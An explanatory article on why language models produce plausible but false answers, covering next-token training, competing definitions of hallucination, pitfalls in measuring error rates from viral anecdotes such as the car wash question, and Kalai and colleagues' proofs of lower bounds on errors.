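# Plausible but False Answers from Language Models: Why They Arise and How to Measure Them

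## How language models are trained and what counts as a plausible falsehood

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from an enormous body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They sometimes make false statements that look no different from true ones. For example, they may give a wrong date, name a book that does not exist or invent a meaning for an abbreviation. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

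On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" They report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a *Nature* paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's answer was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. A correct answer, which appears in one of the paper's diagrams, is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the replies was "I don't know" or a question about where the abbreviation came from. A garbled sentence in the paper's Methods makes it unclear whether any of the assistants searched the web. Two of the three wrong answers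 fit the four letters, so they look like real answers even though they are false. The way developers train these models explains much of why this happens.

### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

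$$\hat p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token, and each factor is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. A program that only assigns probabilities to next tokens therefore also assigns probabilities to entire sentences and documents.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until real text receives high probability. The amount of text is very large. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

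$$L(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

The formula averages the negative logarithm of $\hat p(x)$, the probability the model gives a text $x$, over texts from the training distribution $p$. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the loss is a sum of one penalty per token. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

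Now take the words "X was born on …", where X is a private person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. That text does contain a great many sentences of the same form about other people, and a date nearly always follows. Suppose the model then meets a sentence giving X's birthday, which could be any day of the year with equal chance. Treating a date as a single token and ignoring leap years, three ways of spreading the probability give these results:

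| What the model expects after "X was born on" | Average penalty when a date follows |
|---|---|
| All 365 dates equally | 5.9 |
| "an unknown date" with 90%, all dates equally with the remaining 10% | 8.2 |
| One particular date with 99%, the other dates equally with the remaining 1% | 10.5 |

The first row has the lowest penalty, so pretraining pushes the model towards writing some date in that position and away from admitting ignorance, because such admissions rarely follow those words in the training text. X's real birthday enters the formula only through the text. A sentence with a false date gets the same penalty as one with the true date if the model gave both the same probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also notes that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

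Training on the same loss produces correct answers when the text supports them. Einstein's birthday appears many times, always with the same date, so giving that date high probability lowers the loss. Spelling follows regular patterns, and large models rarely get it wrong. We should expect errors on facts that follow no pattern and are seldom repeated. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a mathematical lower bound on errors.

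The even spread over 365 dates is a reasonable forecast when the program has no information about the date. The falsehood arises when the program turns the forecast into text, a step called sampling. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats. It draws one of the 365 equally likely dates, and the resulting sentence, "X was born on 10 September", doesn't show that the other 364 were just as likely. Such a sentence will be right about once in 365 times.

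The 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, shows this happening with a real person. It describes asking an open-source model three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. The prompt requested the day and month, and only if the model knew them. The model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but the correct date is in autumn. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be much the same each time. That answer can still be wrong, and a repeated wrong date may look more trustworthy than three different ones.

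### Post-training and search

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, points out that a model fresh from pretraining continues a user's text instead of answering it. Post-training teaches the model to answer, usually in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of the model's own answers, marked to show which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result. Post-training can favor true answers in a way that pretraining could not, because a rater can prefer the correct answer and a program can reject the wrong one, but only when the rater or program is able to check. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training has reduced hallucinations considerably, and they attribute part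 of what remains to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

Many assistants can also search the web before they answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish models that rely on their parameters alone from models that use tools such as a search engine. Search can supply a fact that was missing from the training data, but not a birthday that nobody has published. The assistant can also misreport the documents it finds. A model's error rate without search is therefore a poor guide to its error rate with search, and vice versa.

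### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Anyone counting hallucinations has to decide what to check the model's statements against and how firmly the model must state a falsehood for it to count.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first decision with Sherlock Holmes. A model is given a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might mark it right.

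Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, call an output a factual hallucination if it contradicts verifiable knowledge, and a faithfulness hallucination if the supplied text does not support it, even if the output is true. "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" is a factual hallucination, since Jon Fosse won it. If a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations and a model's summary states that it beat them, the summary is a faithfulness hallucination. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong if it repeats a mistake in the article.

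The faithfulness sense is the older one. According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Hallucinations are also labeled "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but papers use "extrinsic" differently. In work on summaries, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source cannot confirm, though it may still be true. Yona and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that are false about the world.

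Liu and colleagues try to bring these uses under one formula. An evaluator first fixes a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for cases where sources disagree. The evaluator then splits the answer $y$ to an input $x$ into its separate claims, $C(y)$. The answer hallucinates if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

where $T$ gives each claim the verdict true, false or unknown. One false claim is enough to condemn an answer of any length. A claim that nobody can check counts as unknown, and does not condemn it.

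The second decision is whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. Suppose the assistant had written, "I'm not sure, but PGGB might be a fund." Yona and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because they reserve the word for errors stated without suitable qualification. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, agree, and treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. Much of the literature has no such rule. Of the papers they audited, which had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of these papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

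Whether hedged errors count as plausible falsehoods can change a result considerably. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". About 44% of the attempted answers were wrong, but only about 33% were both wrong and unhedged. The second figure also depends on what counts as a hedge, and the raters did not count "likely". ChatGPT's reply about PGGB is similarly hard to classify, because it began by noting that the letters can mean different things in different contexts but did not warn that the answer might be invented.

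Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the objection that a language model does not misperceive anything but is indifferent to truth. Some philosophers therefore prefer "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false accounts that fill a gap in memory with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is worded. The choice of term matters less than a practical difficulty that the linguist Kees van Deemter raised in *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) and that Kalai and colleagues cite: a real answer may contain many claims, some too vague to be plainly true or false.

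Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, collects examples from systems that write reports. One question is whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". In another example, a basketball summary said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because it misleads the reader, but a definition that requires a literal falsehood would not. Errors also differ in severity, which a plain count ignores. A medical summary that wrongly says the patient vomited could change the treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

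### What an error rate needs

Measuring how often a model is wrong requires a population of questions, a rule for drawing questions from it, a rule for marking the answers, and a denominator. In the PGGB example, all three answers were wrong, but they were answers to a single question that the researchers picked as an illustration, so the result does not establish an error rate of 100%.

In Sadi and colleagues' results, the error rate varied greatly with the population of questions. On fully specified general-knowledge questions, 28.9% of the attempted answers were wrong, compared with 67.2% on specialist questions with the referent removed. The models and the marking scheme were the same in both cases, so neither figure is a general error rate for these models.

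The way researchers select questions can have a similar effect. Alansari and Luqman built HalluScore, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method). They began with 1,500 questions in Arabic and, after quality checks, ran them through several models and kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations. They later added more questions without testing them this way, for a final set of 827. The design is sensible for studying failures or comparing models on hard material, but an Arabic speaker can't use a high error rate on HalluScore to estimate how often an assistant will get an ordinary question wrong.

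Raters can agree closely and still share an error, as happened in the study by Sadi and colleagues. Two raters scored the replies and agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time in the sample both had marked. A later audit found that they had usually marked replies as incorrect when these only asked which person or team the user meant, although the study's own rules classed such replies as abstentions (responses that decline to answer). The audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them replies to the questions with a missing referent. Without the correction, the number of wrong answers to those questions would have been nearly twice as high.

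The choice of denominator can even reverse the direction of a finding. When Sadi and colleagues made questions vague by removing the referent, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. As a share of all questions, however, wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Correct answers fell much more, from 59.9% to 31.8% of all questions.

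## Single wrong answers offered as proof

Reports of famous mistakes by language models usually omit how many questions the model was asked. Someone publishes one exchange, or a handful, and readers argue about what it shows. One such argument began in June 2022 over GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. People on both sides published enough detail for others to check their work.

### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

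The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, and Hofstadter described the results in *The Economist*. One question was "When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt?" GPT-3 answered October of 2016, as slides from the National Academies show. It also gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was clueless, with a "mind-boggling hollowness" just beneath its flashy surface.

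GPT-3's answer to the Channel question was wrong, but the question was not complete nonsense. In 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel, in about 11 hours.

The replies used a trick from 2020. Soon after GPT-3 came out, Kevin Lacker showed that it would answer almost any question. Asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, it answered one. In response, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI put a short introduction before Lacker's questions, describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. Once the introduction was combined with two examples of nonsense, GPT-3 began to use the phrase.

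In 2022 "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, tried a similar prompt on Hofstadter and Bender's questions. Rictic tossed a coin to decide whether each question would be nonsense or real, made one attempt, and published it in full. GPT-3 distinguished the nonsense questions from the real ones. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski instructed GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" where appropriate, and it did so for the questions about the bridge and the Channel.

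Such a large effect from a few words is less surprising in a model trained to continue text, where a question starting with "When was" is usually followed by a date. The model's earlier answers are also part of the text it continues, so one invented answer makes another more likely.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He also thought the prompt was flawed because people say things like "yo be real" to sensible questions too, when nobody could be expected to know the answer. His own prompt began with an example of each of three allowed responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

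Davis then asked GPT-3 some 25 questions. It answered "yo be real" to three meaningful ones, including whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" to nine that a person could answer from general knowledge. Davis considered five of these quite easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. GPT-3 tried to answer seven questions and got five right. It correctly answered that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on 8 April 2024, but then wrongly gave the same answer for 7 April.

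Davis judged this better than chance but "certainly not reliable", and warned that the sample was very small. He said he had published every question he ran with this prompt. Nearly all of them were meaningful, so the test mainly shows how readily GPT-3 dismissed sensible questions, rather than how well it caught nonsense. He also ran some of them with rictic's exact wording, which did not offer "I don't know" as a third option. Without that option, GPT-3 again replied "yo be real" to the questions where it had done so before, but gave wrong answers to those where it had said "I don't know".

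Reruns in the LessWrong comments showed that GPT-3's answers varied with chance and settings. One commenter used rictic's prompt to ask who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, got "yo be real", and inferred that GPT-3 treated whatever it didn't know as nonsense. A second commenter asked again and got "Amos and Abigail Harding". More attempts produced "Amos and Arvilla Harding", "yo be real", and the names of Harding's parents. The second commenter then had the program generate 20 candidate answers each time and keep the most probable. This gave another wrong couple for Harding but improved other answers. The answer on whether Galileo ever visited San Marino changed from a flat denial to a statement that there was no record of a visit. The same setting also spoiled a correct answer, changing a no to "yo be real" when the question was whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

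When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter and Bender's questions without any special prompt. By then the questions had been in print for months.

### What one failure can establish

One wrong answer is enough to refute the claim that a model never makes that kind of error. The bridge exchange showed that GPT-3 could state an absurd event as fact and give a date for it, but not how often it did this or whether it lacked the ability to recognize nonsense.

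Sometimes it only matters whether an error can happen, and one wrong answer is enough to show that. If an assistant has once invented a drug dose in answer to an ordinary question, a hospital knows it can't drop the human check, even if nobody has measured how often this happens. Likewise, a lawyer who learns that an assistant has invented a court case still has to check its citations.

Arram Sabeti pointed out in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, an essay that followed up Cammarata's trick, that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something, but not that it doesn't. A slightly different prompt may get a much better result, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Failures under many varied prompts are stronger evidence, though never conclusive.

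Sabeti's own test illustrates this well, partly because he published the unfavorable results too. With temperature at zero, GPT-3 identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. At first it dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, and the error went away. He counted the question as a success, so the first-pass score on sensible questions was 28 of 36. He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples, and GPT-3 dismissed six of them, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He did not include these eight in the total. He also counted a sensible question as a success if GPT-3 treated it as sensible but answered it wrongly, as when it said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox.

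Critics replied that needing the right prompt is itself a defect. One LessWrong commenter made the point with probabilities. In ordinary text perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense, but after an announcement that some questions will be nonsense, the share might be one in three. Suppose a model should object only once it is 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which is odds of 4 to 1. The question's wording then has to raise the odds by a factor of 8 if the model starts from one in three, but by about 40,000 if it starts from one in 10,000. The figures are guesses, but they show how much easier the announcement makes it to reach that threshold. After the announcement, crude clues such as two words that rarely occur together might be enough.

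This reply is valid as a criticism of GPT-3 as people used it. Most users don't warn a model that their next question may be absurd, so the error rate without a warning is the one that matters to them. But the reply doesn't show that GPT-3 was unable to tell sensible questions from absurd ones. GPT-3 did respond to differences between them when the prompt included a warning, although Davis and Sabeti both found that it then rejected sensible questions as well.

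Anyone who wants a rate from a published failure needs facts that usually don't come with it: how many questions the person tried and how they chose them, the full prompt, the settings, the number of repeats and the exact version of the model. The number of tries alone can make a rare error look typical. If a model's error share is $e$ and errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ tries is

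$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-e)^n$$

If a model answers 2% of questions wrongly, someone who asks it 100 questions has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone who asks only ten questions of a model that is wrong 20% of the time has almost the same chance, 89%. Both people can post one real mistake, and readers can't tell from the posts that one model errs ten times as often as the other. The same arithmetic applies to an enthusiast who posts the best of many answers.

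The answer also depends on which model is asked. The company Opper lets visitors put a question to a panel of models. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models on the panel, including GPT-4o, voted yes. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a different panel of five, including GPT-5.4, voted no, which is correct. Even the first result was less clear than the vote suggests, because Claude Opus 4.5 voted yes but retracted that answer in its explanation.

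### Failures that disappear after publication

Published failures often disappear when someone repeats the question. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. He got yes twice, no once, and once a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. He also asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. The first reply was that there was no definitive answer, and the next day's reply recommended the match.

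Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label training data, and he suspected that they were correcting embarrassing answers by hand. OpenAI denied this, and Smith later said that he was wrong. OpenAI may have changed the model without announcing it, but chance could also explain much of what he saw. Of four answers that someone generated to the campfire question, three were to use the match and one was that either would do.

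Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has said that developers often patch failures he posts publicly. A developer could do this on purpose, by training on the published examples, or by accident, by collecting web pages that discuss them. Either way, a correct answer to the old question doesn't show that the model can now handle others like it, so testing for that requires new questions of the same kind.

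In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models tend to fix such failures. He took nine prompts that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had failed when Marcus tried them in 2020. One described two trophies on a table and the addition of another, and GPT-2 completed it with a total of five. A newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander also gave the newer version 4.5 out of six on prompts that Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3. He tried a similar example each time to rule out that OpenAI had added Marcus's prompts by hand.

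The comparison is still statistically weak because it included only prompts that an older model had failed. When a model's answers vary by chance, some failures will become successes on a second try even if the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the old models alongside the new one would have shown how much of the gain was luck. The gain was larger in a later rerun, in March 2023, when GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data, but one of them rephrased a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

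Marcus and Alexander both expected GPT-4 to make many errors, but they disagreed about what such errors meant. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many within a day of getting the model. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same. Marcus took the errors as a sign that language models lacked an internal model of the world, which more data would not supply. Alexander answered that a five-year-old had scored 73% on Marcus's questions, against 63% for GPT-3, and that nobody concludes from this that the child lacks some part of the mind. One child's answers to a few questions are also too little evidence to settle the dispute.

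Alexander had written that GPT's failures prove, in Marcus's view, that purely statistical AI is a dead end. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. Alexander's essay now uses "provide evidence" instead. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalled private emails on the same subject. He wrote that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

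Alexander did make a bet, for $100, with a commenter called Vitor. It concerned image generators, whose mistakes are not false statements, but it tested the same idea about scale. The two agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained glass image of a library, where a woman carries a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best model got three of the five right in every detail, with ten images allowed per prompt. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the scores along the way:

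| Date | Model | Prompts fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own marking |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022, Alexander scored Imagen at 3 out of 5 and declared that he had won. Readers objected, and professional image labelers gave it 1. In 2025 the writer Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won.

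Vitor later pointed out that allowing ten images per prompt favored the models. A generator that gets a scene right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten images. The extra attempts probably made little difference at the end, since Alexander says GPT-4o produced its images on the first try.

Marcus conceded the bet the next day, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he denied that success on five prompts, public for three years, showed that image models had mastered combining parts into wholes. Within minutes he found a new failure by asking GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. It got the picture wrong all four times. Alexander himself had reported that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt. The bet is good evidence that the failures on those five prompts were not permanent, but neither it nor Marcus's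 hand-picked examples show how often GPT-4o fails on new prompts of the same kind.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. IBM described skeptics on social media who saw confirmation that AI isn't intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question. The mistake is bad advice more than a false statement of fact, but it was soon measured, unlike most viral failures.

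In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question through Opper's service, with no other instructions and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". On a single try, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, and 33 were never right. His scores add up to 106 correct answers in 530, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% from the single round. One try per model therefore gave a fair estimate of the group's accuracy but was misleading for some models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single try but then scored 0 out of 10, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then scored 6 out of 10.

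Sonar's one success also qualifies Sabeti's claim that a good answer proves an ability. It chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the later runs it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. With only two options, a correct choice can easily be an accident. People also found the question harder than one might expect, since only 71.5% of the 10,000 who answered the same forced choice said drive.

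The surrounding prompt mattered as much here as it had for GPT-3. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the distance set at 100 meters and a reasoning template called STAR in the prompt. With the template alone, the model said to drive in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. With the template inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, it said to drive in 6 of 20 trials with one and 0 of 20 with the other. A single answer from any of these trials could have been cited as proof of what Sonnet 4.6 can or can't do.

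A rate measured on one question, however precise, applies only to that question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a broader set of everyday problems for *The Model Says Walk*, in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated requirement. The requirement applied in 142 of them. The models were usually right, but they did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash.

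| Questions | Models | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The viral question, in the original post | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The viral question, ten times per model | 53 | 80% |
| Problems where an object must be at the destination | 14 | 38.5% |
| All 142 problems with an unstated requirement | 14 | 15.8% |

The rows also differ in their models and scoring, so the fall from 80% to 15.8% isn't due to the questions alone. Still, the viral post was a poor guide to how well models give practical advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the viral question in all ten runs but answered 60% of the problems in the third row correctly. GPT-OSS-120B's results varied between tests. It was right once in Wunderlich's ten runs. When Li and colleagues directly compared the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive", "drive" was higher in all six of their wordings of the car wash question. On the 142 problems, however, it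 had the lowest score of the 14 models.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, designed to catch models out. They kept tasks that a strong model failed and reworded those it passed. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the tasks. The researchers say this result exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

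To turn the anecdote into a test that could also catch lucky answers, Li and colleagues built a second set, CORE-100. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one pair a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry, so driving is no longer necessary. Five human raters judged each version, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the right action. The researchers fixed the wording before they queried any model and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files, so that nobody could quietly change the questions afterwards. They also registered their analysis in advance, balanced the order of the two options and asked every question seven times. Their main measure is

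$$S=p_A-p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the edit has removed the requirement. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the first kind right and has an $S$ of 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action 100% of the time when it was necessary and 18% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% and 31% of the time, and the human raters 96% and 10%. The raters' figures somewhat overstate their accuracy, because their agreement also determined which scenarios were kept. All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Repeating the viral question could not have revealed that they were applying absent requirements.

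The paired versions also test prompts that seem to fix a failure. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on the earlier, broader set by nine points, counting only questions it got right in all ten runs. On CORE-100 the same instruction lowered $S$ by 0.04, because the model became more likely to infer requirements that weren't there. Davis had found much the same problem with the "yo be real" prompt, which led GPT-3 to give that reply to sensible questions too.

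Kévin's question did point to a real weakness, though nobody could have known that from four answers. In CORE-100, as in the broader set, the models most often missed a requirement when something had to be at the destination. In one scenario, the question is whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, and on average only 46% of the models' answers were to drive.

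## Mathematical arguments that next-token training produces errors

A proof can cover every model that meets its conditions, including future ones, whereas the failures described so far came from particular models and a better model might have avoided them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a pretrained language model errs. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so the errors it predicts do not come from copying false statements.

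The proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. It shows that any language model can also be used to judge statements, and that a model whose judgments are often wrong must also write falsehoods, unless its probabilities depart from the training text in a way that pretraining discourages.

### From writing answers to judging them

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts. Each text belongs either to $V$, the valid texts, or to $E$, the errors. For a question about someone's birthday, $V$ contains the right date and "I don't know", and $E$ contains the 364 wrong dates. The training distribution $p$ gives probability only to valid texts. The model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate is the probability that a text drawn from it is an error:

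$$\mathrm{err}=\hat p(E)$$

The researchers then set up a test they call "Is it valid?" Half of the items are valid texts sampled from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Someone who gives every item the same label is wrong half the time.

A language model's probabilities can supply the labels. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and to call it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, is the share of test items that this rule labels wrongly. Theorem 1 connects it to the error rate:

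$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\left|\hat p(T)-p(T)\right|$$

Here $T$ is the set of texts that the rule classifies as valid, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model's output falls in $T$ and how often training text does. Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer prompts. It replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

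The factor 2 arises because the texts in each half of the test have only half their usual weight. An error that the rule accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the rule accepts only texts that the model writes with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.

Now suppose the rule rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the test, which is 20% of real text. If $\delta$ is 0, the model also places 20% of its output among the texts that the rule rejects. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and at most $|V|$ of them are valid, so valid texts account for only a small part of that 20%, at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output. The rest must be errors. If $\delta$ is above 0, the model may place less of its output among the rejected texts, so the theorem subtracts $\delta$ as well.

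The lower limit can be close to the true error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the training text always answers with a date. The model has memorized the birthdays in half of the questions, and for the other half it gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date for these people, including the right one. The rejected right dates make up a quarter of the test, so the misclassification rate is 25%. Doubling this rate gives 50%, from which we subtract $|V|/|E|$, which is 2/364 or about 0.5 percentage points, and $\delta$, which is 0. The lower limit is therefore 49.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

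### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Suppose 80% of a model's output falls in $T$, compared with only 60% of real text. Training could then lower the loss simply by scaling down the probabilities of all texts in $T$ and raising the rest to compensate. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, write out the calculation. If training multiplies the probabilities in $T$ by $1+\alpha$ and rescales everything to add up to 1, the loss becomes

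$$\ell(\alpha)=L(\hat p)+\log\left(1+\alpha\,\hat p(T)\right)-p(T)\log(1+\alpha)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the slope of this curve is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, which is 0.2 here, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not 0, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make such adjustments should finish pretraining with a small $\delta$.

A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A model can be calibrated in this weak sense without having learned anything about which texts are true. For example, a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0.

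The 2025 preprint from OpenAI supports the claim about pretraining with two graphs of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. This evidence is indirect. Two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), used the graphs earlier in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and pointed out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the calibration in their proof. Anyone with the training text could estimate $\delta$ directly by comparing the shares of that text and of the model's output that lie above the threshold.

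### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 is hard to apply without knowing the misclassification rate. Theorem 3 replaces that rate with a quantity that can be counted in the training data. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the answers to other questions don't help predict it. Each training example is a question followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know".

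If the answer to a question is missing from the training data, the rule for judging answers does no better than chance. Suppose it accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates. It has a 265/365 chance of rejecting the right date and, on average, a 100/365 chance of accepting a wrong one. The average of these two chances is one half, however many dates the rule accepts. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 cancels this half, so the model's error rate must be at least roughly the chance that the next example answers a question whose answer is missing from the training data.

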